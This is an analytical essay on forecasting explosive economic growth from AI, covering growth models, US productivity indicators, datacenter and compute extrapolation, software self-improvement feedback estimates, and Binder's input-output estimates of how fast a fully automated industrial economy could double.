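AI wouldn't have to be a perfect replacement for people. In many of the models that Davidson reviewed, the crucial condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily machines replace workers, rises above 1. Enough machinery, perhaps a very large amount, can then make up for any missing worker. Automating a fixed list of tasks and then stopping isn't enough, because it raises growth only temporarily in the models of Aghion and his colleagues.

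Davidson took several objections seriously, including regulation, slow physical experiments and weak links (a few tasks that machines can't do and that hold back everything else). He still put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half. Large economies such as China's have grown 10% a year while catching up, and some businesses grow by 30%. Neither example is very close to a whole world growing at 30%, because a fast-growing country or business can trade with slower ones.

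His overall estimate combines two judgments. He thought there was more than a 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time, and more than a one in three chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth. Multiplied together, these give more than 10% for explosive growth this century. An appendix gives his own figure as about 30%. (Erdil and Besiroglu describe that 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but in Davidson's report it is the overall probability.)

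Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't strictly need the ideas in the loop. Suppose that technology stands still, that AI workers can do every job, and that each one costs c dollars in computing hardware and electricity. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends it on more AI workers and more machines. If work by humans or AIs accounts for 70% of production, the growth rate is proportional to s / c^0.7. Using US figures for the workforce and the stock of capital, growth exceeds 30% a year when

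c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They then estimate c from the human brain, which might perform the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At the hardware prices they used, a dollar of hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so matching a brain cost about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved much more.

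This is a surprisingly low threshold, but the calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If every AI worker also needed a robot costing, say, $30,000, the cost per worker would triple and growth would fall from 30% to about 14%. That is more than four times the current rate, but no longer explosive by their definition. The result therefore depends less on growth theory than on whether AI can do all the work, including physical work, and at what cost.

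Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and find none of them decisive. Regulation is one of the more serious. To prevent explosive growth, though, governments would probably have to coordinate worldwide for a long time, while AI got cheaper and the reward for defecting grew. They say critics who cite limits on land or energy rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow. They also accept that the standard models could be wrong about history, since some economists believe good institutions matter more than the number of people having ideas. They give even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, because they are unsure about both the models and the AI.

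### What growth statistics show so far

If AI had begun to restore the loop, some economic statistics should eventually reflect it. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests, such as whether productivity growth was rising and whether a larger share of income was going to the owners of capital. With US data up to about 2014, five of the tests pointed away from explosive growth. The other two found trends towards it, but these were so slow that it would not arrive until around 2100.

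The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes a regular version of this exercise for the US, with 12 indicators. It used to call this the Takeoff Tracker and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. In the update of July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) found no decisive evidence of a transformation:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| None | Output growth; labor productivity growth; total factor productivity growth (output growth that more labor and capital don't explain); capital's share of spending on electronics, including suppliers; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
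| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |

The electronics indicator is especially relevant to AI takeoff. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up paying for capital and how much for labor, across the whole supply chain. Capital's share would be 100% if machines made electronics without any human work at any stage, but it has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

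The two strong results are less impressive than they sound, because both indicators have been rising for a long time and the lab's method can count a continued rise as strong evidence. For each indicator, the lab uses data from about 1997 to 2019 to simulate a range of normal values, which it centers on the indicator's 2010 level instead of extending the earlier trend. An indicator counts as mild evidence if its latest one-year average is at or above the 80th percentile of that range, and as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th.

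Chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong categories if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators moved independently. Six are in those categories, but several of the six measure overlapping kinds of capital. The results are also changing only slowly. In May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported no evidence for seven indicators, mild evidence for three and strong evidence for two. The lab's earlier copy of the tracker has the same totals, and by July only real interest rates had changed category, from no evidence to mild.

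Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He argued that companies had spent years reorganizing around AI and were starting to see the benefits. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Brynjolfsson cited fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%, but official figures released on 20 February showed an annualized 1.4%, which may explain part of the gap.

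Building datacenters also raises GDP, even if using them makes no one more productive. Mint cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effects of this investment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

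The change is clearer in the information sector. St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This is roughly where an early sign should appear, since British manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected total output. But many small sectors grow quickly for a while without ever changing overall growth, so this is only modest evidence of a coming acceleration.

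Davidson expected signs of explosive growth to appear first in statistics on AI, then in those on information technology, then in national figures for productivity and capital, and a little after that in world output. Steady growth in world output of about 3% a year is therefore good evidence that explosive growth hasn't started, but much weaker evidence about growth in the 2040s.

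## Extrapolating datacenter capacity

Some forecasters extrapolate computing capacity rather than world output because AI workers can't run without computing. It limits their number roughly as food limited early human populations. A company with a trained AI can start another copy as soon as it has a spare chip, so the number of AI workers is the total amount of computing divided by the amount each worker needs. That number grows when new chips are added or when better software lets each worker run on less computing.

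80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* shows how quickly gains from better software and more chips can compound. Its example starts with 10 million "digital workers" that can complete open-ended projects. For the past five years, the number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year because of better software. Three years of tripling would turn 10 million workers into 270 million on the same chips, and doubling the number of chips would then bring the total to 540 million.

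### Converting chips into workers

A simple formula for the conversion is

workers = chips × share of chips running workers × operations per chip ÷ operations per worker

The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses satellite images to track 93 large datacenters built for AI. It put their capacity at 17 gigawatts (GW) in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The other numbers in this example are assumptions:

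- Each chip needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 17 GW can run 10 million chips.
- Companies use half of the chips for training and experiments, which leaves 5 million to run workers.
- Each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Each AI worker needs the same amount, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's rough figure for the human brain, so one chip runs one worker.
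- Chips run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. The 5 million AIs therefore do as much work as about 22 million employees.

An AI worker might easily need ten times as much computing as this, or a tenth as much, so the number of workers could be anywhere from 2 million to 220 million. But if computing grows 2.5-fold and software efficiency triples each year, the number of workers grows 7.5-fold a year, and a tenfold error moves the forecast by only about 14 months. That's why forecasters who use this method argue more about growth rates than about how much computing the brain does.

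A more serious weakness is that the formula measures how much thinking AIs can do, not how much work they can finish. If an AI can't do an essential part of a job, millions of copies can't do that part either. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots, an extra AI would eventually earn less than its chip costs, because everyone would already have more expert advice than they could use.

### Different measures of capacity

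The example started from gigawatts, but forecasters also measure capacity in electricity used, servers, computing power and money. These are growing at very different rates:

| Quantity | Latest value | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all datacenters | 485 TWh in 2025 | 17% in 2025 |
| Electricity used by AI-focused datacenters | Probably at most 210 TWh in 2025 | 50% in 2025 |
| Power capacity of 93 large AI sites | 17 GW in September 2026 | Tenfold in two years |
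| Number of AI servers | | 18-fold since 2020, or 60–80% a year |
| Computing power of all AI chips | | About 3.3-fold a year |
| Power needed by the leading AI supercomputers | | 2.0-fold a year, 2019–2025 |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | | 2.5-fold a year, 2019–2025 |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies | Over $400 billion in 2025 | 75% expected in 2026 |

Datacenters used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, after their use grew 12% a year for five years, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The 2025 figures for electricity and spending come from IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

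The limit of 210 TWh is an inference from those figures. All datacenters together used 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If AI-focused use grew by 50% and other use didn't shrink, AI-focused datacenters used at most 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025. More than half of datacenter electricity therefore still went to ordinary work such as storing files and running websites.

Datacenters also use less electricity than their capacity would allow. The world's datacenters have a capacity of 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Running at full power all year, they would use about 1,050 TWh, roughly twice what they used in 2025. This is partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

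*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips doubles every seven months. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* dates that trend from 2022. Sales of AI computing have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because new chips soon make up most of the stock.

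Electricity use is a particularly poor guide to how much work AI does. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are giving AI much more demanding tasks, such as making videos or working through long projects, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A forecaster who assumed that AI's work grows only as fast as datacenter electricity use would probably badly underestimate that growth.

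### Matching the growth rate to the starting point

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when datacenters would use as much electricity as the whole world does now. World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Starting from 485 TWh, the time needed at a growth rate g is

years = ln(28,600 / 485) / ln(1 + g)

| Growth rate | Where the rate comes from | Years needed |
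|---|---|---|
| 17% | All datacenters | 26 |
| 50% | AI-focused datacenters | 10 |
| 100% | Power needed by the leading AI supercomputers | 6 |

(Power plants generate somewhat more than people consume, because some electricity is lost in the wires. A target of 30,000 TWh gives the same answers after rounding.)

Only the 26-year forecast uses a growth rate and a starting point from the same system. The 50% rate is for AI-focused datacenters, which started from at most 210 TWh and so would need at least 12 years to reach the world's current electricity consumption. The 100% rate is for individual clusters. A cluster that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 TWh, and it would need almost 12 years of doubling to reach the same level. The six-year forecast applies the growth rate of the largest few datacenters to all the world's datacenters.

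The largest clusters can grow faster than the world's total stock of chips because companies can put more of their new chips in one place. This can continue only for a while, as with OpenAI's rising share of the world's computing. The clusters' growth rate is useful for forecasting the next big training run, but not for forecasting how many AI workers the world could run.

The 17% rate isn't safe to extend either, because it averages fast growth in AI-focused use with slow growth in other use. If AI-focused use was 210 TWh in 2025 and kept growing 50% a year while other use grew 5%, total use would reach about 1,900 TWh in 2030 and be growing by about 40% a year. The IEA projects half as much, 950 TWh, or growth of 14% a year. Its forecast depends on AI-focused use only tripling by 2030, which means growing about 25% a year on average, half the 2025 rate.

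### What could slow the construction

The IEA made that projection in April 2026. Shortages kept it close to the previous year's projection despite a boom in investment. The IEA's November outlook was only slightly higher, at 1,000 TWh in 2030.

**Power.** Planned datacenters in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more electricity than the local grids can supply at their peak. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports that in many places developers wait years for a connection. Some plan to generate their own power instead. By August 2026 they had proposed about 180 GW of gas plants for datacenters in the US, 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW elsewhere. But proposals are a poor guide to what gets built. In April the IEA expected only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering datacenters by 2030, and found that about a fifth of the US projects had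 begun clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so on-site power may not be much quicker than waiting for the grid. To be reliable, on-site power also requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the datacenter needs.

**Chip factories and memory.** High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, is scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, is also scarce. AI companies could at first increase their chip supply by taking factory capacity from other buyers. In a 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%. If AI's use of those factories grew 60–80% a year, as fast as the number of AI servers, AI would take up all their capacity in about five or six years.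 After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as companies built factories or got more out of each one.

**Construction time.** Solar and wind farms take one to five years to build, about the same as some very large datacenters, but Tom's Hardware reports that transmission lines can take three to five times longer. Local opposition adds delays, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 US datacenter projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

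**Finance.** A 75% rise would take the largest technology companies' capital spending to about $700 billion in 2026. Five more years of 75% growth would take it to about $11 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's world output. The IEA says datacenter investment is already too large for companies to fund from their balance sheets, so it depends on lenders and shareholders staying optimistic. In its November outlook, the IEA expects another $4 trillion of investment by 2030, or about $800 billion a year if spread over five years. Worldwide datacenter investment was $565 billion in 2025, so the IEA isn't assuming that the current surge in spending will continue.

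None of these limits is permanent. Shortages raise prices, and high prices fund new turbine and memory factories, which is why the IEA sees room for faster growth after 2030. But for the next few years, the evidence favors extrapolating AI's electricity use at a growth rate well below 50% a year. Computing capacity can grow faster than electricity use because each new generation of chips does more computation with the same power.

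### Software growth on a fixed stock of chips

Forecasters who expect a very fast takeoff often think that software progress could avoid these delays, because it doesn't require connecting new datacenters to the grid. In a software-only explosion, AIs improve their own software, which lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who then improve the software again.

Whether progress speeds up depends on a number that forecasters call r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Computer hardware provides an example of the same calculation. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. That is about 4.2 doublings of investment and 19.9 doublings of computing power, so r was about 4.8. (The article describes this as a fivefold gain for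 each doubling of investment, but its figures imply almost five doublings, or about 27-fold.)

Suppose AIs do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. When r is 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, so each doubling takes as long as the last. When r is above 1, they more than offset it, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

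If twice as many researchers would work twice as fast on problems of the same difficulty, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling that takes six months gives:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

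With r at 2, software efficiency would reach infinity in less than two years if progress met no limit.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year, based on a 2024 estimate. They assume that research effort, which includes people and the computing they use for experiments, also tripled each year. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is exactly at the threshold.

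But they also collect other estimates of software progress, and small differences between these decide whether r is above or below 1. If research effort still triples each year:

- Progress of 1.5-fold a year, one estimate for training small models, gives an r of 0.4.
- Progress of 2.5-fold, the same researchers' estimate for the largest models, gives 0.8.
- Progress of 3.5-fold, which takes in improvements beyond initial training, gives 1.1.
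- Progress of tenfold, from a 2026 estimate that also includes those improvements, gives 2.1.

Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now more than tripling each year while software progress continues at the same rate, r is lower than these figures imply.

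An r above 1 also doesn't determine how far the process would go. In March 2025 Davidson estimated that an explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress ten. Forecasters were more doubtful in a 2025 study by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR asked them whether growth in effective computing, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) at 8%.

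### Whether experiments, data and hardware must keep up

Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth eventually, but they doubt that software alone could start it. In their interview with Patel, Besiroglu said the estimates of returns to software research are ambiguous even if research needs only thinking. He argued that research also needs experiments, which require chips. If AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, they will eventually be waiting for experimental results.

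Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time thinking and half running experiments. Even if AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would only finish twice as fast. If experiments took a tenth of the time, it could finish ten times as fast. So the objection depends heavily on how much researchers could do without more experiments.

Besiroglu gave several reasons to think that software progress depends heavily on hardware. Traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly in line with hardware, and AI software began improving faster when companies began using much more computing power. Labs with many chips also produce more of the important advances than universities do. Several of those advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways of using more computing power effectively. Erdil added that the feedback loop would be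 much stronger if hardware grew along with software, and stronger still if companies also collected more data by using AI in the real world.

The way AI companies use their chips offers some support for extrapolating datacenter capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. That suggests experiments are valuable, although companies might also use chips freely because good researchers are even scarcer than chips.

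Patel replied that computing power and software might have grown together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI once overtook Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Erdil accepted the example but not the conclusion, because a company can be short of good ideas or chips, so a badly run lab can lose despite having more hardware. For him, the relevant question is how far software can improve when research effort grows enormously and the supply of chips doesn't.

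Patel also cited a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers expected to make about a third of their usual progress with one thirtieth of their computing. If that relationship held more widely, progress would be proportional to computing raised to the power 0.32, and a tenfold cut in computing would only halve progress. Erdil doubted that it would hold, because a single researcher with few chips can still use ideas from colleagues who have plenty, which wouldn't be possible if the whole industry had few chips.

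Patel's better argument was that improved software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Besiroglu estimated that running an AI as good as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps 100 times cheaper. If training also comes to need less compute, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments of a given size. The extra experiments help only if small experiments can guide the design of larger AIs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some software improvements help more at large scale, and researchers would still need large experiments to find those.

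In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, 82 improvements have together made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People made most of that progress. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already very fast version, and they contributed little. The speedrun is evidence that researchers can find large gains without more chips, but it is a favorable case because experiments on such a small model are cheap.

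No study has settled how well research effort can replace computing. One attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two was inconclusive, and Besiroglu noted that companies rarely increase one input far more than the other. He also said that a software-only explosion would be quite likely if human-level AI arrived in 2027. AI would then have reached that level without a huge increase in computing, which would mean that much of the progress had come from software. So the disagreement is partly about when AI will be able to do the research.

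### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues test the feedback against 2026 data. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training computing. In their model, this happens when

r × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software on AI capability > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Past AI models suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

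The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the researchers think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Crossing the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

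At 9% per point, a doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by about half. AI then speeds up its own development, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people.

This is a useful first estimate, but it can't show that an explosion is far off. It averages over more than a year, and the benefit of each point is probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation also combines Claude Opus 4.8's ECI score with a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the paper's numerical estimates very loose and says a long, rapid acceleration remains possible, since the evidence for each bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

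The feedback could also cross the threshold and then weaken. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves software to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the easy ones. Progress may slow sharply once those are gone. For example, if two training steps each use half the computing and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can never more than double. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential has the same limit.

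*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress. In its model, such a period can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Companies that share improvements can reach self-amplifying progress together even when none could alone. Measuring the feedback inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

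AI could also become much better at research without becoming much better at other work. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it takes longer to find out whether a business strategy or a medical treatment works. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate only on easily checked tasks than across all of AI's abilities. The number of AI workers would then be a poor guide to economic growth, because many would be good at only a few kinds of work.

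Cunningham and colleagues also extend their model so that better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data. The software feedback currently has a strength of about 0.56, and the threshold is 1. The other loops add to it in the extended model, so they would need to contribute only about 0.44 more. The researchers haven't estimated these loops, and they expect the larger economic ones to be slower. Adding chips requires memory, power plants and factories, so the combined acceleration could happen only as fast as companies could build them.

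## Estimating how fast a self-reproducing AI economy could grow

People currently build the power plants, chip factories and memory factories that AI companies are waiting for. If AIs and robots could do all of that work and also build more AIs and robots, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back growth. The economy could grow as fast as its machines could reproduce themselves. Several researchers have estimated that rate by assuming full automation, and mostly find that the economy would double in between a few months and two years. These estimates don't show whether full automation is attainable.

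### Growth from reinvested output

An economy grows when it adds machines and buildings faster than the old ones wear out. Suppose it reinvests a fraction s of its output, needs k dollars of capital (machines, buildings and other lasting equipment) for each dollar of yearly output, and loses a fraction d of its capital to wear each year. Then

growth = s / k − d

The values below are illustrative:

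| | Human economy | Machine economy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output reinvested (s) | 25% | 90% |
| Capital per dollar of yearly output (k) | $3 | $1 |
| Capital lost to wear each year (d) | 5% | 20% |
| Growth a year | 3.3% | 70% |
| Doubling time | 21 years | 1.3 years |
| Growth if new capital takes an extra year to build | 3.1% | 43% |

The machine economy reinvests more because robots don't need homes, restaurants or holidays. It gets more output from each dollar of capital because its factories run day and night, although they also wear out sooner.

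People couldn't get the same result just by saving more. At a 90% saving rate, the human economy would grow 25% a year according to the formula, but it would soon run out of people to operate the new machines. Each extra dollar of capital would then add less output, so k would rise and growth would fall. In the machine economy, the new capital includes new workers, so k can stay the same.

Construction delays matter much more when growth is fast. If capital takes an extra year to start producing, the growth rate g has to satisfy

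(1 + g) × (g + d) = s / k

For the machine economy, 1.43 × 0.63 is about 0.9, so the economy grows 43% a year and doubles in 1.9 years. By the time a factory opens, the economy is 43% larger than when the factory was paid for, so the factory adds proportionally less. The human economy grows only about 3% during the same delay, so the delay has little effect on it.

### Von Neumann's growth model

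This formula treats all capital as interchangeable. But a robot needs steel, motors and chips in particular amounts, and a surplus of one can't always make up for a shortage of another. The mathematician John von Neumann accounted for this by modeling an economy as a set of processes, each of which turns some goods into others in fixed proportions. Firms choose only how much to run each process. Nothing comes in from outside, so the economy can't use more of any good than it produced in the previous period, as *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains.

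The model then finds the fastest rate at which every good can grow together. A growth factor of 2, for example, is possible if some combination of processes produces at least twice as much of every good as it uses. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) applies the same mathematics to biology, with chemical compounds in place of goods.

Suppose, ignoring wear and delays, that a robot can either make four tonnes of steel a year or assemble two new robots a year, each of which needs two tonnes. With 100 robots, 50 can make 200 tonnes of steel while the other 50 use it to assemble 100 more robots, so the population doubles every year. If steelmaking becomes half as fast, two thirds of the robots have to make steel, and growth falls to 67% a year. Growth falls by a third rather than a half because robots can be moved from assembly to steelmaking.

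The result depends heavily on the economy being closed. If each robot also needed a gram of some metal from a mine that couldn't expand, the economy could eventually add only a fixed number of robots each year, and its growth rate would fall towards zero. In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, the metal would not be accumulable, just as human workers mostly are not today.

### The three stages of an industrial explosion

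The most influential recent account of physical growth after AI is Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). An industrial explosion is accelerating physical production once AI and robots build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages:

- **AI-directed human labor.** AIs take over the thinking and tell human workers what to do. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
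- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace the human workers. With current physical technology, the whole physical system could reproduce itself about once a year.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build structures within the limits of physics. Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves and comparisons with living things to argue that these machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

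Several smaller gains could multiply to produce the tenfold rise. For example, if former office workers doubled the physical workforce, AI guidance made each worker 2.5 times as productive, and factories ran for twice as many hours, output would rise tenfold (2 × 2.5 × 2). But these are one-time gains. Once everyone follows good instructions and the factories never close, further growth has to come from more machines or better technology. A tenfold rise over five years would still mean average growth of 58% a year, so world output could grow explosively before robots replaced any factory workers.

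Yearly doubling in the robot stage is demanding but not implausible. In the reinvestment formula, an economy that reinvests 90% of its output and loses 20% of its capital a year doubles annually if it needs 75 cents of capital per dollar of annual output, a quarter of what the illustrative human economy needs. This growth doesn't require robots to invent anything, which fits Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth.

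### Estimating the rate from industrial data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's model to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

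Binder's model covers 398 industries. For each, it specifies the materials, equipment and buildings needed to produce a dollar of output, and how quickly the equipment and buildings wear out. Binder replaces human workers with two new industries, one making robot bodies and the other selling AI computing. A robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time employees because it works almost all the time. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the datacenter, and does the mental work of 130 workers. The model otherwise keeps production methods as they were in 2017.

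Binder then made the model gradually less favorable. In the table, each row keeps the costs in the rows above it:

| What the model includes | Current operating hours | Round-the-clock staffing, normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
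| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder thinks a robot economy would probably fall between the last two columns. The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference, while operating hours and the share of output that people consume matter a lot. With a simpler assumption that the economy reinvests half its output, Binder finds that it doubles every 20 months.

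He also says that making the robots and computing ten times as expensive wouldn't significantly affect growth. In his own model, however, a tenfold cost increase at current operating hours lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25. That is still very fast, but the economy would be about five times its starting size after five years instead of 16 times.

Binder found broadly similar rates when he applied a coarser version of the model to 18 rich countries, so the estimate doesn't depend on an unusual feature of American industry. He left Ireland and the United Kingdom out of the median because their data gave misleadingly high results.

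Methods faster than those of 2017 may also be possible. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets factories adapt to robot labor, for example by using cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and includes production methods from US tables going back to 1947. Binder's central estimate then falls to between four and eight months. Older methods can be faster because they use less machinery and more labor, which the robot economy has plenty of.

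An economy that reinvests most of its output can grow faster with flimsy buildings than with durable ones. Suppose a durable factory needs $1 of capital per dollar of yearly output and loses 3% of its value a year, while a flimsy one needs 70 cents and loses 15%. An economy that reinvests 10% of its output grows 7% a year with durable factories but shrinks slightly with flimsy ones. If it reinvests 90%, it grows 87% a year with durable factories and 114% with flimsy ones. At that rate, the extra factories built with the savings on construction more than make up for the faster loss of value.

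Yearly doubling is therefore well supported if we assume the automation that most skeptics doubt. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder assumes this automation.

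### Prices and physical costs

Growth can look even faster when estimated from a robot's price. At $30 an hour, a robot working nonstop does about $260,000 of work a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument, starting from a manual job that pays $50,000 a year. It assumes that a robot would return at least five times that, or $250,000 a year, and concludes that the robot population could double in months even if it grew only by reinvesting its own earnings. Outside investment could speed this up until factories were building robots as fast as they could.

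If robots doubled every six weeks, there would be about 400 times as many after a year. But the $260,000 is the price of human work, and that price would fall as robots became common. Robots also need factories, machine tools and power plants, which make up most of the economy and take much longer to pay for themselves. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output and datacenters are 0.5%, while construction is about 20% and machinery 17%. A six-week payback is therefore a good reason to expect a rush of investment in the first robots, but weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could double.

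Binder's tables are in dollars too, but this is less of a problem. If the price of steel doubled, every industry would spend twice as much on it, but a tonne of steel would still build the same number of machines, so the maximum growth rate would not change. This holds as long as a dollar spent in an industry buys roughly the same mix of goods for everyone. It fails when an industry combines very different products, such as ordinary electronic parts and the most advanced chips.

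A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem and suspected that advanced chip production would be the hardest part of the economy to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delays by expanding the industry more. The commenter doubted that money could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings. Binder acknowledged that his data might hide the problem within a larger industry. An item that makes up a small share of total cost can still be important if nothing else can replace it.

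Binder also measures physical output rather than GWP, because he expects machines to make goods so cheap that GDP becomes misleading. So a forecaster can't treat his yearly doublings as doublings of GWP.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy produces too many services and consumer goods, and too little machinery, to grow at its maximum rate. In von Neumann's model, the best way to get more of almost anything in the distant future is to shift first to the economy's fastest-growing mix of industries, then produce the desired goods near the end. This result is called the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey often does best to go out of the way to join a fast road.

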